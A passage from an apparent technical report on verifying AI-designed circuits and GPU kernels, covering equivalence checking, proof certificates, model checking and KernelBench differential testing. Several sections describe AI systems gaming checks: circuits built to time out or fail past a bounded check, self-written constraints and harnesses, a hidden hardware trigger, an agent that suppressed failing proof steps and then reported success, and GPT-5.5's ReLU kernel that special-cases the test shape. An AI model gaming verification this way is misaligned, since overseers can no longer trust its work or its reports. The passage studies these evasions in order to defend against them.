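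An equivalence checker joins the old and new circuits into one larger circuit, called a miter. *Datapath Combinational Equivalence Checking With Hybrid Sweeping Engines and Parallelization* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard construction. Both circuits receive the same inputs. An XOR gate compares each pair of matching outputs and outputs 1 if they differ. An OR gate combines these results, so the miter outputs 1 whenever the circuits differ on any output bit. In the example, the missing fourth bit counts as 0.

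Software then translates the miter into a logical formula that requires it to output 1, and passes the formula to a SAT solver, a program that searches for true-or-false values that satisfy a formula. If the solver finds such values, they give an input for which the circuits' outputs differ. If it proves that none exist, the circuits are equivalent, at least as the formula describes their gates. *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* (2026) includes this qualification when it describes the method.

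The inputs a and b have two bits each. The three lower output bits come from the same gates in both circuits, so they cannot differ. The old circuit's fourth output bit is 1 only when all four input bits are 1, so both numbers are 3. The solver therefore returns 3 × 3 as a counterexample, and engineers can confirm it by running both circuits on that input.

The designer may still be right to remove the bit if the rest of the chip never sends a 3 to input a. Engineers can add a constraint that a₁ and a₀ are not both 1, which leaves 12 of the 16 input pairs. None of these makes the miter output 1, so the removal is correct. As with the bits that AlphaEvolve removed from Google's TPU circuit, the removal is correct only while the rest of the chip sends numbers within range.

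Engineers therefore need separate evidence that the constraint holds. They can prove that the circuit feeding the multiplier never produces a 3, or they can include that circuit in the miter so that the solver considers only values that can reach the multiplier. A designer that writes the constraint itself could exclude exactly the inputs on which its circuit fails.

### Matching points inside the circuits

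A larger circuit may have hundreds of input bits, and each extra bit doubles the number of possible inputs. Solvers don't try them one by one, but the search can still take too long. A rewritten circuit usually keeps much of the original's internal structure, though, and equivalence checkers exploit this with a method called sweeping.

The checker first runs both circuits on many random inputs and notes which pairs of internal wires carry the same value every time. It then tries to prove that each pair is equal, starting near the inputs. After each proof it merges the two wires, which makes the rest of the miter smaller, so there may be little left to prove when it reaches the outputs. The checker uses the random inputs only to choose which pairs to try, so an unlucky choice can waste time but cannot produce a false proof.

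Chen and colleagues illustrate this with a miter from an industrial arithmetic circuit. Simulating about a million random inputs took less than a tenth of a second and identified 113 pairs of wires that might be equivalent. Removing repeated structures left 48 pairs. The SAT solver proved many of these equivalent almost instantly but failed on ten, even with an hour for each.

The hard pairs contained long chains of XOR gates, which are common in multipliers because multiplication involves adding many partial products. Changing any one input of an XOR gate changes its output, so a solver can infer little about a chain until it has fixed every input. For two 16-bit multipliers, SAT solvers could not prove within 12 hours that the middle output bits were equal.

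A method called exact probability-based simulation took four minutes. It gives every input a carefully chosen probability of being 1, for example 1/3 for one input and 1/5 for another. The four combinations of these two inputs then have probabilities of 1/15, 2/15, 4/15 and 8/15. No two sets of these combinations have the same total, so each function gives a wire a different probability of being 1. An AND gate gives 1/15, for instance, and an XOR gate gives 6/15. Two wires with equal probabilities therefore compute the same function.

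But with N inputs, the numerator of these fractions has up to 2^N binary digits. Two 32-bit numbers make 64 inputs, so one wire would need about 2 million terabytes. Chen and colleagues save memory by processing the digits in blocks, but the work still doubles with every added input. Their program therefore chooses between this method and a SAT solver for each pair of wires. On 50 industrial arithmetic circuits, it proved 23 more than ABC, a widely used open-source program for optimising and checking circuits.

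### Why multipliers need algebra

Before about 2000, equivalence checkers mostly relied on binary decision diagrams, which are like flowcharts that test one input bit at a time and end in 0 or 1. If two circuits compute the same function and their diagrams test the bits in the same order, the reduced diagrams are identical. This makes them easy to compare, but they can be hard to build. Randal Bryant proved in 1991 that the diagram for the middle bit of a product grows exponentially with the width of the numbers being multiplied, whatever the order of the tests. His proof applies only to these diagrams, and other methods can do better.

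One alternative is to treat the wires as whole numbers and use ordinary algebra. A half adder, which adds two bits a and b, has a sum bit s = a + b − 2ab and a carry bit c = ab. The carry is worth 2, so the full output is s + 2c = (a + b − 2ab) + 2ab = a + b. Repeating this through a multiplier's adders can show that the multiplier's output equals the product of its inputs, without checking input values one by one.

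*RTLREX* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combined such algebra with ordinary equivalence checks. Its system uses a language model to reconstruct readable RTL from a netlist, which reverses the usual direction of design but requires the same kind of proof. For each of 30 netlists from a 2022 contest, the system recovered RTL and proved it equivalent to the original. Ordinary checks were enough for 15, algebra was enough for six, and the other nine needed both.

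The largest netlist had 91,584 gates and 830 input bits, and computed a sum of 13 products. RTLREX built an intermediate circuit that kept most of the original gates but arranged the final addition more regularly. An ordinary check could prove this circuit equal to the netlist because the two shared so much structure. An algebraic proof then showed that the intermediate circuit was equal to the new RTL. The language model helped plan such proofs, but separate software had to prove each equivalence, so engineers did not have to trust the model's plans.

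Tang and colleagues also criticise an earlier tool for accepting a circuit when its check timed out without finding a difference. RTLREX counts such cases as unknown. If a timeout counts as a pass, wrong circuits that are hard to check can pass, and an AI designer can exploit this by making its circuit hard to check on purpose.

Engineers have applied formal proof to much larger components. Roope Kaivola and colleagues at Intel reported in 2009 that they had made it the main way of validating the Core i7 processor's execution engine, which carries out all of the processor's microinstructions. They used symbolic simulation, which runs a circuit on variables instead of particular numbers, and stopped using conventional test campaigns for that component. The work took about 20 person-years and did not cover the whole processor, but it shows that a company can rely on proof for a complicated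 commercial component with enough effort.

### Circuits with memory

The circuits discussed so far are combinational, meaning their outputs depend only on the current inputs. Most chips also contain registers, whose stored values can make the same input produce different outputs at different times. Circuits with registers are called sequential, and two of them are equivalent if they always produce the same outputs when they start from matching states and receive the same inputs. *Property Checking By Logic Relaxation* (2016) expresses this as a requirement that the miter output 0 in every time frame.

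The easiest case is a rewrite that keeps every register. The checker pairs each old register with its new counterpart and treats the stored numbers as extra inputs. It then proves that, if the paired registers agree now, the outputs agree now and the registers will still agree at the next tick. If the registers also agree when the chip starts, this single combinational check proves that the two circuits' outputs agree at every tick.

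When the registers do not match so neatly, engineers can run a bounded check. The checker links, say, 30 copies of the miter, one per tick, each passing its register contents to the next, and proves that the outputs agree at every tick. This covers every possible sequence of inputs, but only for 30 ticks. A designer that knows the bound could evade the check with a circuit that behaves correctly for longer than that and then corrupts a result. For example, a 32-bit counter could trigger the fault when it reaches its last value, which would take about 4.3 seconds at a billion ticks per second.

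Induction can remove the bound. The checker proves that the circuits agree for the first k ticks after starting, and that whenever they have agreed for k ticks in a row, they also agree at the next one. Together these results cover every tick. But the proof attempt can fail even when the circuits are equivalent, because the solver may start from a combination of register values that never occurs in practice. The engineers then need to find an additional fact that rules out that combination.

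Retiming often creates this difficulty. Engineers move registers across logic to reduce the longest delay between two registers. Suppose a circuit inverts a bit and stores the result, and the new version stores the bit first and inverts it afterwards. The two outputs can match at every tick, but the registers always hold opposite values, so a checker that requires them to be equal will fail. The checker has to use the fact that one is the inverse of the other, and it also has to check the starting values. If the old register starts at 0, the new one must start at 1, or the first output will be wrong. In a large design with thousands of moved registers, finding all such relations can be harder than proving them.

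### From a C program to a circuit

Sometimes the trusted reference is a C program rather than another circuit. The program has no clock, but the hardware may spread a calculation over several clock ticks, so the checker gives both the same inputs, waits an agreed number of ticks, and compares the results. Synopsys and Cadence sell tools that do this. In *FormalRTL*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used an academic tool to check RTL written by GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.

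Their system splits the C program into its functions and has a language model write RTL for one function at a time. The tool compares each piece with the corresponding C code, and if they differ, the model receives the counterexample and tries again. The test designs included 16-bit floating-point arithmetic and operations on HiFloat8, an 8-bit number format for Ascend AI chips, so they are close to the circuits an AI system might design for its own use.

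Li and colleagues ran the system 20 times on each of 23 modules. First-attempt success rates ranged from 5 to 95% across modules. After up to 20 repairs, the rate was at least 85% for all but two modules, which had to spread their work over several ticks and reached 70 and 80%. The lowest first-attempt rate, 5% for a 16-bit subtraction routine, rose to 95%. Much of the improvement came from counterexamples. For another module, the final success rate was 95% with them and 55% without. Splitting the design also mattered, since no run succeeded when the models had to write the 16-bit adder as a whole.

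A proven circuit can be inefficient. The generated HiFloat8 multiplier took up 37% more area than an engineer's version and was 85% slower. Engineers could still use it as a trusted starting point because they can check each later improvement against it.

*FormalRTL* has a weakness as a safeguard because the AI also writes the harness, the code that specifies what the checker compares. The harness gives both versions identical inputs, sets the number of ticks to wait, and requires the outputs to match. If it excluded difficult inputs or left out an output, a faulty circuit could pass. Li and colleagues give the model example harnesses to follow, which should reduce mistakes but would not stop a model that was trying to get a faulty circuit past the checker. People or fixed software could write the harness instead, since it follows largely from the C function's inputs and outputs.

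### How much proofs catch that tests miss

The gap between testing and proof is very large in *NotSoTiny* (Ghorab, Alberti-Binimelis et al., 2025), a benchmark built from circuits that members of the Tiny Tapeout community submitted for manufacture. In each of its 1,114 tasks, a language model has to rewrite a module removed from one of these designs, using the rest of the design as context. The original module serves as the reference.

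The designs came with their own tests, and 95 to 97% of the generated code that compiled also passed them. Qwen3-Coder, the best of 11 open models, wrote code that compiled in 86.8% of attempts, but an equivalence checker proved the code equivalent to the original in only 23.4% of attempts, or about 27% of those that compiled. If the rest of the compiled code was wrong and the tests passed about 96% of what compiled, they accepted roughly 95% of the wrong designs.

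That estimate probably makes the tests look worse than they were. The models had no written specification, so some of their modules may have differed from the original in ways that did not affect the larger design. The checker may also have failed to prove some correct modules equivalent. The tests were still poor, though. Half of the projects had at most one statement that checked a result, and the median test suite exercised about 67% of the code. Newer models would presumably score higher, but that would not make these tests more thorough.

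Ghorab and colleagues had to discard many tasks because their checker could not prove the original module equivalent to itself. They ran the same general script on all 3,062 candidates, and it succeeded on only 1,114. A human expert could no doubt have adapted the script to many of the others, but an automatic checker that rejects good designs this often would pressure engineers to make exceptions. The proofs for circuits with memory also have a stated limit of 30 ticks, so they could miss a fault that appears later.

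Timing is also difficult for AI designers. In *Rethinking LLM-Based RTL Code Optimization Via Timing Logic Metamorphosis*, Xu, Li and Wang (2025) rewrote 153 pieces of RTL to make them more complicated without changing their behaviour. In a traffic-light controller, for example, they split the green phase into three parts and added intermediate steps before yellow. They then asked GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to simplify the circuits, and compared the results with what Yosys, an open-source synthesis tool, produced from the original versions.

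The models handled complicated logic well but complicated timing less well. On the altered control circuits, GPT-4's versions took up 7.93 times the area of the Yosys baseline, while Claude's took up 0.55 times. GPT-4 tended to insert registers and divide the work further instead of merging the unnecessary steps. Xu and colleagues used formal verification and simulation to confirm that their complicated versions matched the originals, but they scored the models' rewrites on wires, cells, area, delay and power, none of which measures correctness. A model could score well by deleting something the circuit needs. An extra register can also delay an output by a clock cycle, so a sequential check is especially important for rewrites that add registers.

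### What the proof rests on

When a solver finds a difference, engineers can check it by trying the input, but when it finds none, they receive only the answer "unsatisfiable" and have to trust everything that produced it. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) reports errors in four solvers, including the widely used z3, that made them answer "unsatisfiable" for a formula that had a solution. For a miter, this would be a false proof that two circuits are equivalent.

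The translation into a formula can also go wrong. If the translator misreads a line of Verilog, the solver may correctly prove something about a different circuit. Philipp found a related error in a fifth solver, which produced valid proofs about a different problem from the one it was given. Errors can also occur at the last step, when the checker prints its result. In one experiment, swapping two commands in an early version of Philipp's own checker made it print "verified" for every proof it rejected, and the altered program still passed its formal verification. Philipp then extended the verification to cover printing.

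Constraints are easier to misuse, since adding one takes a single line. Philipp cites an industrial report of a coding agent that used an assumption to suppress failing proof steps and then reported success. The equivalent for the small multiplier would be assuming, with no evidence from the rest of the chip, that input a is never 3.

AI systems have begun to edit the tools as well as the circuits. In *LLM-Assisted Co-Optimization of RTL and Synthesis Algorithms via Bottleneck Analysis*, Ouyang, Luo and colleagues (2026) let some language-model agents rewrite RTL while others change how ABC turns it into gates. This reduced power by an average of 13% on 16 designs. Each proposed change must pass an equivalence check before synthesis, but the paper does not name the checker. That check cannot catch errors that the altered ABC introduces during synthesis, so engineers would also need to compare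 the finished netlist with the RTL. ABC has its own equivalence checkers, including those that RTLREX used, but it would be unwise to run this comparison with a copy of ABC that the agents could edit.

All of this software runs on a chip, and in self-referential co-design, an AI system may have designed parts of that chip. SAT solvers usually run on ordinary processors, though, so a faulty matrix unit in an AI accelerator would not affect them. An accidental fault in the processor would probably crash the solver or spoil a proof rather than produce a convincing false one. A deliberate fault is more worrying because the solver's input includes the designer's next netlist. A designer that had hidden a trigger in an earlier processor could, in principle, put the pattern that activates it in a later circuit.

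### Proofs that a small program can recheck

Engineers can avoid trusting the solver by requiring a certificate, a file that records why the formula has no solution. In LRAT, a common certificate format that Philipp describes, each step lists the earlier facts that justify it, in the order in which to use them. For the small multiplier, with the constraint on input a, the formula includes these four facts:

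1. The fourth output bit is 1, since the miter must output 1 and no other bit can differ.
2. If the fourth bit is 1, a₁ is 1.
3. If the fourth bit is 1, a₀ is 1.
4. a₁ and a₀ are not both 1.

The certificate needs only one step, "contradiction, from 1, 2, 3, 4". A checking program sets the fourth bit to 1 because of fact 1. Facts 2 and 3 then force a₁ and a₀ to be 1, which fact 4 forbids. The program does not have to search, so it can be far simpler than the solver. The certificate also shows that the proof relies on the constraint, since the step fails without fact 4.

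Certificates for real circuits first establish many intermediate facts, each with its own list of reasons, but checking them works the same way. *Efficient Certified RAT Verification* (2016) presents a checker that its developers proved correct using ACL2, a program for constructing and checking mathematical proofs. The checker verified a proof with 68,667 added facts in less than nine seconds. Some solvers built specially for circuit equivalence also produce proofs. Those in *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* write one when they find two circuits equivalent and return "unknown" when they cannot finish.

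Even a simple checker can contain errors, and Philipp found some in three existing ones. He therefore had AI agents write two checkers for most certificate formats, each with a formal proof that it accepts only valid certificates. Separate agents wrote the two checkers, and different tools verified them. People review the specifications but not the code or the proofs. The two checkers could still share a mistake, because the agents that wrote the second could read the definitions and proofs behind the first.

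The certificate starts from the formula, so checking it cannot detect that the formula describes the wrong circuit or includes an unjustified constraint. Engineers have to check for these errors separately, for instance by using two independently written translators and reviewing every constraint.

Philipp's analysis leaves out attacks on hardware, but certificates help there too, because they are files that engineers can copy to another machine and recheck. Engineers could use an older processor that no AI system helped to design, or chips from two manufacturers with no shared circuits. The formula should also come from a trusted machine, since a compromised one could supply a valid certificate for a different formula. A deliberate fault in the solver's machine would then not be enough to get a wrong circuit accepted.

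## Verifying a hardware design that has no reference circuit

An equivalence proof needs a second design that engineers already trust, and a new part of an AI accelerator often has none. When AlphaEvolve rewrote a TPU circuit, Google's engineers could compare the result with the circuit it replaced. If they instead wanted a block that decides which of 16 matrix units may read next from a new kind of memory, they would have no existing circuit to compare it with. A C program can define what a multiplier should compute, but it has no clock, so it can't easily define how long a matrix unit may wait or what happens when two units request access in the same clock cycle. *VeriInteresting* (2026), a study of how language models write Verilog, lists the need for a trusted design as a drawback of equivalence checking.

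When a hardware design has no reference circuit, engineers have to write the specification as tests and properties. Proofs can still be sound, but they cover only what the engineers specified.

### What a description leaves open

The gaps start in the written description of the circuit. Tan, Meng and Lyu (2026), in *Bridging the Semantic Gap from Natural Language Specifications to RTL*, give the example of a divider whose description states only how its numbers relate:

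dividend = quotient × divisor + remainder

Dividing 17 by 5 should give 3 with a remainder of 2, since 3 × 5 + 2 = 17. But a quotient of 0 with a remainder of 17 also satisfies the equation, since 0 × 5 + 17 = 17. A circuit that always outputs a quotient of 0 and copies the dividend into the remainder would therefore satisfy it for every input. Requiring the remainder to be smaller than the divisor rules that circuit out, but no remainder is smaller than 0, so engineers need a separate rule for division by zero. They also have to specify the clock cycle on which the answer will be ready.

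Tan and colleagues measured how much this matters on five difficult tasks from RTLLM, a public set of circuit-writing problems. For each task, they had a language model write ten circuits from the same description. Depending on the task, the ten circuits behaved in four to nine different ways, and between none and six of them passed the official tests. When a model first spelled out the missing requirements, the number of behaviours fell to between one and three, and five to ten circuits passed. After one round of corrections, all ten circuits behaved the same way on every task and passed. The official tests matter here because all ten circuits can implement the same wrong reading of the description.

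### Simulation and coverage

Most hardware verification still relies on simulation, according to *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* (Zheng, Imperial and colleagues, 2026). Engineers write a testbench, a program that feeds inputs to the simulated design and compares its behaviour with what they expect. They choose some inputs by hand, and software generates others at random within set rules.

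Engineers use coverage measures to judge when they have tested enough. One of these, code coverage, measures how much of the design's code the tests have run, but it can reach 100% while a bug remains. For example, an arbiter is a circuit that controls access to something shared, such as a memory port used by two units. Unit 0 requests the port by setting the wire r₀ to 1, and the arbiter grants the request by setting the wire g₀ to 1. Unit 1 uses r₁ and g₁ in the same way. Suppose a designer writes only two lines, g₀ = r₀ and g₁ = r₁. Testing each unit's request separately runs both lines and sets every wire to both 0 and 1, so code coverage is 100%. But when both units request the port at once, the arbiter grants both requests and the units' data collides.

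Functional coverage counts situations that engineers listed in advance. The report will show that no test had both units send requests in the same tick only if someone listed that situation. Otherwise, the report will look complete. Coverage also counts only what happened during the tests, so a testbench that sends both requests but never checks the grants can reach 100% and still pass the faulty arbiter. Zheng and colleagues conclude that no single measure can establish that verification is complete.

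### An arbiter that never grants anything

Engineers can also write assertions, which are rules that must hold at every clock tick. They usually write them in a language called SystemVerilog Assertions. A simulator reports any assertion that a test breaks. A model checker tries to prove that no sequence of inputs can break an assertion.

The obvious first rule is that the arbiter never gives two grants at once. Under this rule, a model checker rejects the two-line arbiter and returns the double request as a counterexample. But it accepts a circuit whose grant wires always carry 0, because a circuit that never gives a grant satisfies the rule, even though both units wait forever.

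A second rule, that every request eventually gets a grant, excludes this design, assuming that units keep requesting the port until they get it. The two rules still accept an arbiter that ignores requests and grants the port to unit 0 on even ticks and unit 1 on odd ticks. It never grants the port to both units at once, and neither unit waits long, but it wastes the port on units that did not request it. A third rule can forbid grants without a request.

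The three rules still don't limit how long a request can wait. An arbiter could serve unit 0 a million times for each time it serves unit 1 and still satisfy them, because every request eventually gets its grant. If unit 1 copies a running model's intermediate values to a monitor, a long enough delay could make the monitor useless even though the arbiter passes model checking. Engineers can add a limit, such as eight ticks, which rules out very slow arbiters but doesn't determine which unit has priority.

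| Arbiter | Never two grants | Every request eventually gets a grant | No grant without a request | Every request gets a grant within 8 ticks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies each request to its grant | Fails | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Never grants | Passes | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| Alternates and ignores requests | Passes | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Serves unit 0 a million times per grant to unit 1 | Passes | Passes | Passes | Fails |
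| Serves unit 0 three times per grant to unit 1 | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Takes turns | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |

The arbiter that never grants satisfies the first rule, which engineers can write as "if g₀ is 1, then g₁ is 0". A statement of the form "if P, then Q" is true whenever P is false, and in this circuit g₀ is never 1. Engineers call the proof vacuous because the rule holds but never applies. They can detect this by asking the model checker for a run in which g₀ becomes 1, and they should give the proof no credit if no such run exists.

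Vacuous proofs are fairly common when AI writes the properties. Tan and colleagues had DeepSeek-V4, an open-weight language model, write about 18 properties per task for parts of a floating-point unit and of the OR1200, an open-source processor. Of the properties the tools could run, 8% for the floating-point unit and 11% for the processor were never triggered in any proof or simulation. A count of passing properties would include these vacuous ones.

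A vacuity check can't find a missing rule. The arbiter that ignores requests gives plenty of grants, so the first two rules apply to it and hold. Engineers discover the gap only if they think of the third rule.

### Bounded and unbounded proofs

Like an equivalence checker, a model checker can prove a rule for a fixed number of ticks or for all of them. The simplest unbounded method collects every state the circuit can reach. The checker starts with the state after a reset, adds every state the circuit could enter at the next tick, and repeats until it finds nothing new. The turn-taking arbiter only needs to store which requester went last, so it has two states. The two request wires allow four combinations, so there are eight cases to check. If no case produces two grants at once, the arbiter will never give two grants at once, however long it runs.

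Each bit of memory can double the number of states. A block with 300 register bits may have about 2 × 10^90 states, too many to check one by one. Model checkers therefore describe large sets of states with formulas, or use induction as equivalence checkers do. On big designs they may still fail to finish, which leaves the engineers with a bounded result.

Rules with the word "eventually" need a different kind of counterexample. No finite simulation can show that such a rule fails, because the grant could still come at the next tick, however long a unit has waited. A model checker instead searches for a loop, a series of states that the circuit can repeat forever while a request goes unanswered. For the arbiter that never grants, the loop is a single state. Replacing "eventually" with "within eight ticks" makes the rule easier to test and also rules out million-tick delays, which the original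 wording allowed.

### AI-written circuits and their proofs

*AutoVeriFix* (2025) has language models write both a circuit and its tests. It defines a useful measure of a testbench, the share of passing designs that are wrong. According to Ghorab and colleagues' figures, about 72% of the best model's designs that passed the projects' thin tests had no equivalence proof, though some of these may still have been correct.

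Xiong, Han and colleagues (2026) provide stronger evidence in *CKTFORMALIZER*. They simulated designs again after software had turned them into gates. One of their comparison systems, an agent using GPT-5.6 Sol, wrote SystemVerilog directly for the RTLLM problems. Of its designs that passed simulation as RTL, 81% passed again as gates. The rest failed, perhaps because SystemVerilog tolerates mismatched widths and incomplete assignments whose effects a first simulation can miss.

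CktFormalizer has the same model write circuits in a hardware language built inside Lean, so the model can attach proofs to them. On 30 small problems, the model first wrote the circuit, the specification and the proof in one attempt, and Lean accepted 16 of the proofs. When the model could work step by step and see what it still had to prove, Lean accepted 19. One of these proofs covered every possible stream of inputs to a detector that signals when its input changes from 0 to 1.

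For comparing an original circuit with a revised one, Xiong and colleagues use a statement of this form:

for all x and t: H(x, t) → orig(x, t) = revised(x, t)

Here x is a stream of inputs, t is a tick, and H stands for the assumptions, such as how the circuits start. If H is never true, the proof is vacuous.

The 19 proofs are also limited because, in the one-attempt mode, the model that designed each circuit also wrote its specification. If the model misread the problem, the same mistake could appear in both, and the proof would still succeed. A proof against a specification fixed by someone else gives a much stronger guarantee, and engineers could use the same method with specifications they supply themselves.

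The proofs also cover only the Lean version of each circuit. Separate software translates it into SystemVerilog, so Xiong and colleagues test the SystemVerilog separately. A divider and a memory block both passed Lean's type checks, which catch errors such as mismatched widths, but failed in simulation. The divider never finished, and the memory block incorrectly signaled whether it was full.

It is hard to know how well such results carry over to accelerator blocks. The 30 problems came from VerilogEval, a popular set of exercises. *Veri-Sure* (2026) categorized all 156 problems in VerilogEval's second version and found only nine on basic arithmetic, mostly simple integer operations. It also found few problems on protocol controllers, buffers and multi-cycle calculations, which make up much of an accelerator.

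### How often finished chips need another version

Human teams also release designs that pass their checks and turn out to be wrong. *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* from Siemens, which sells verification software, reports that only 5% of survey participants working on custom chips said the first version from the factory was good enough for production, down from 14.4% in 2024. The figure was 24% in 2022 and had been near 30% for about two decades before that, according to Siemens' *Part 12*.

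The fall probably overstates the change. Siemens recruited participants differently from 2024 onwards, so only the last two figures are directly comparable. The 2026 figure is based on 320 people, and 5% of them would be 16 people. Many participants also work on processors and AI accelerators, which are among the hardest chips to verify. Still, these chips matter most for self-referential co-design, and Siemens reports that teams already spend an average of 49% of project time on verification.

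Errors in logic and function remain a major reason for making another version of a design. Survey participants also blamed firmware, security, power and timing, among other things, and Siemens does not claim a single cause. In 2022, design errors were the leading source of functional flaws, and many engineers also complained of incomplete, incorrect or changing specifications. A model checker cannot correct such a specification. Siemens' *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* makes the same point about whole systems, which can pass every formal property and still fail because of how their parts interact.

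Formal methods seem to help. Clarke's *Survey shows continued decline in first-time-right IC design* reports that projects using formal verification needed fewer new versions, according to the 2024 survey. Some of the difference may have other causes, since teams that can afford formal verification may be better staffed.

### What the designer learns from the list

When the model checker is sound and there is no reference circuit, the blind region is the set of designs that satisfy every written property but are still wrong. Anyone with the list of properties can work out which designs these are. For the arbiter, they only need to notice that no rule limits the delay.

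This makes the attack easier than evading random tests, which are likely to catch any fault that isn't rare. If no property covers a fault, it can appear at every tick and the design will still pass with a correct proof of the stated properties.

Sharing the list of properties with the model improves its designs. When Tan and colleagues added the requirements behind the properties to the description, DeepSeek-V4's success rate on the OR1200 tasks rose from 12% to 29%. It reached 40% after one round of corrections based on counterexamples. The same steps raised GPT-5.4's rate from 32% to 46% and then to 63%. Hiding the list may not achieve much, since a capable model can probably infer the usual arbiter rules from its training data.

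In the same system, the language model chooses after each failure whether to change the circuit, the description or the property. Changing the property is sometimes right, because a property may forbid something that the description allows. But a model that can revise properties can also remove one that its circuit violates. Tan and colleagues judged the final circuits with separate tests and reference designs, so removing properties could not inflate their results. Engineers verifying a new block have no reference design, so they would have to keep control of the properties themselves.

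A designer can also fit a design to a check's mistakes without intending to deceive. *Formally-Verifiable and Human-Interpretable RTL Generation with LLM-Guided Stepwise Refinement* (2026) examined benchmark problems whose official tests contradict their descriptions, so that a circuit can pass only by departing from its description. The paper's method proves each circuit against a formal contract, and in one experiment none of its five designs for any such problem passed the official tests. When the method received feedback from those tests, it began to fit its designs to them, as the other systems in the comparison did.

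### Properties written after the design is frozen

The designer can exploit a gap in the list of properties only if the gap remains at the final check. Engineers can freeze the circuit first and then have other people, or a different AI system, write new properties from the description without seeing the circuit or the old list. The designer then has to commit to a circuit before it knows which designs the check will accept. If three teams each had an independent 50% chance of thinking of a missing delay limit, at least one would think of it 87.5% of the time (1 − 0.5³). In practice, they would all read the same description, and if it never mentions delay, all three could easily miss it.

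To find such gaps, engineers using the contract method can ask a language model to list the behaviours that a contract leaves open and then produce designs that differ in them. This would show the engineers what they still have to decide. They can also damage the frozen circuit on purpose. If they raise the arbiter's longest delay from two ticks to two million and every property still passes, they know that a delay limit is missing.

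Independent checks can also expose errors in the original checks. *A Progressive Approach to Synthesizable RTL Design Generation Using LLMs* (2026) traces three of its system's six unsolved problems to official tests that contradicted the description. In one, the circuit had to slow down a clock, and the tests assumed a factor of six that the description never gave. In the other two, the circuits passed a testbench written from the description alone but failed the official one, which showed that the official tests were at fault.

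The main drawback is false alarms. In *Verify the Verifier* (2026), a language model wrote assertions to catch bugs that ordinary testbenches had missed. Of the 167 that reached the formal check, 71 were useful and 86 raised false alarms. Most of the false alarms came from real disagreements between the documentation and the circuit. For example, according to the documentation for a random-number generator, a signal is sent after the software has used up the requested random bits, but the circuit sent it as soon as the bits existed. A formal check on the original, undamaged design removed all 86 automatically. A new block has no such reference, so somebody has to decide each time whether the circuit or the property is wrong, and the AI system that designed the circuit should not make that decision.

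Properties written after a circuit is frozen also lose their value once the designer learns about them. A designer that sees the counterexample from a failed circuit can infer the property and work around it in the next version. Engineers can withhold the counterexample and report only that the circuit failed, or they can write new properties for each round. Neither works for long against an agent that submits hundreds of designs in a night, so the late properties are best kept for the few designs that engineers intend to build.

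## Testing kernels against a reference on sampled inputs

Unlike a new hardware block, a new kernel usually has a trusted reference, because someone has already written the same operation in PyTorch. Proving that the two agree is hard, so engineers run both on the same inputs and compare the outputs. Most systems that write kernels, including Meta's KernelEvolve, rely on this method, which is called differential testing.

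### The KernelBench protocol

*KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo et al., 2025) gave the test its standard form. It has 250 tasks: 100 single operations, 100 short chains of operations and 50 whole neural networks. For each task, a language model receives a PyTorch program that defines the computation and the function that generates the test inputs, and must write a faster program that computes the same thing.

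The evaluation software generates five random inputs of a fixed shape and runs both programs on each. The new program passes if its outputs stay within a set tolerance of PyTorch's on all five. The software then runs each program three times to warm up the GPU and averages the times of the next 100 runs. The speedup is PyTorch's time divided by the new program's, as in a KernelEvolve score. The UK AI Security Institute's *KernelBench*, a version of the benchmark for its own evaluation software, also uses five inputs by default and requires a pass on every one.

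Developers now use these verdicts to train models as well as to rank them. *Kevin* (2025) describes a model that learned to write kernels through reinforcement learning. On 100 KernelBench tasks it had not seen before, 46% of its attempts were correct, compared with 11% for the model it started from. But a kernel that exploits a gap in the test also counts as correct, so training can teach a model to find the gaps. Du and colleagues report that Kevin's developers saw reward hacking during training. Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab, which maintains the benchmark, recommends inspecting any high-scoring kernel by hand. In *KernelBench v0.1*, which announces a revised version, the lab says that designing rewards that resist such exploits is an open problem.

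### A ReLU that does nothing

ReLU, a common neural network operation, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. One KernelBench task applies it to a table of 4,096 by 393,216 numbers, or about 1.6 billion. The test draws these numbers uniformly between 0 and 1, so none is negative and the correct output is the same as the input.

GPT-5.5 took advantage of this on a ReLU task. Its program returns the input unchanged if the input's two dimensions match those in the test. It runs a genuine ReLU kernel for any other shape, so testing more shapes would not expose the shortcut either. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the program passed the standard test with a speedup of 374 times.

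More random draws would not help. If a fault shows up with probability p on each draw, n independent draws all miss it with probability (1 − p)^n. For p = 0.1, five draws miss the fault 59% of the time, and 100 draws almost never do. But if the fault appears only on inputs that the test never generates, p is 0 and the test always misses it, however large n is. If the test had drawn from a normal distribution, as an example task in the original KernelBench paper does, about half of the numbers would have been negative and the first draw would have exposed the shortcut.

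Ouyang and colleagues chose five draws partly because of an experiment with 100 generated kernels. The 50 kernels that passed on five inputs also passed on 100, and the 19 that gave wrong values failed every time. This is good evidence that five draws work about as well as 100 from the same distribution, but it can't show whether the 50 kernels were right on other inputs.

An innocent mistake can go unnoticed in the same way. Softmax turns a list of numbers into shares that add up to 1 by taking the exponential of each number and dividing by the total. The exponential of 89 is too large for a 32-bit floating-point number, so a well-written kernel first subtracts the largest number in the list from every number. Du and colleagues point out that tests can't reveal whether a kernel does this when every input is below 1.

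The ReLU shortcut is also partly a problem with the specification. Ouyang and colleagues describe the input generator as specifying "the exact input tensors that the kernel needs to handle". If we take that literally, returning the input is correct, just as removing a multiplier's top bit is correct if the rest of the chip never sends it large numbers. But nobody who asks for a ReLU means this. Zhang and colleagues consider the shortcut deliberate, and its exact match with the test's dimensions is hard to explain as an accident.

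Comparing the kernel's running time with the fastest time the hardware allows, as *KernelBench v0.1* suggests, would have caught this case without any new inputs. A real ReLU has to read and write all 1.6 billion numbers, about 12.9 gigabytes of data. The H200 GPU that Zhang and colleagues used moves at most 4.8 terabytes per second, so the work takes at least 2.7 milliseconds. For a genuine kernel to be 374 times as fast as PyTorch, PyTorch would have needed at least a second, but the Scaling Intelligence Lab gives PyTorch's time as about 7 milliseconds on a slightly slower GPU. The check would miss a shortcut that saved less time and still ran slower than the hardware's minimum.

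### Hidden inputs and a fairer baseline

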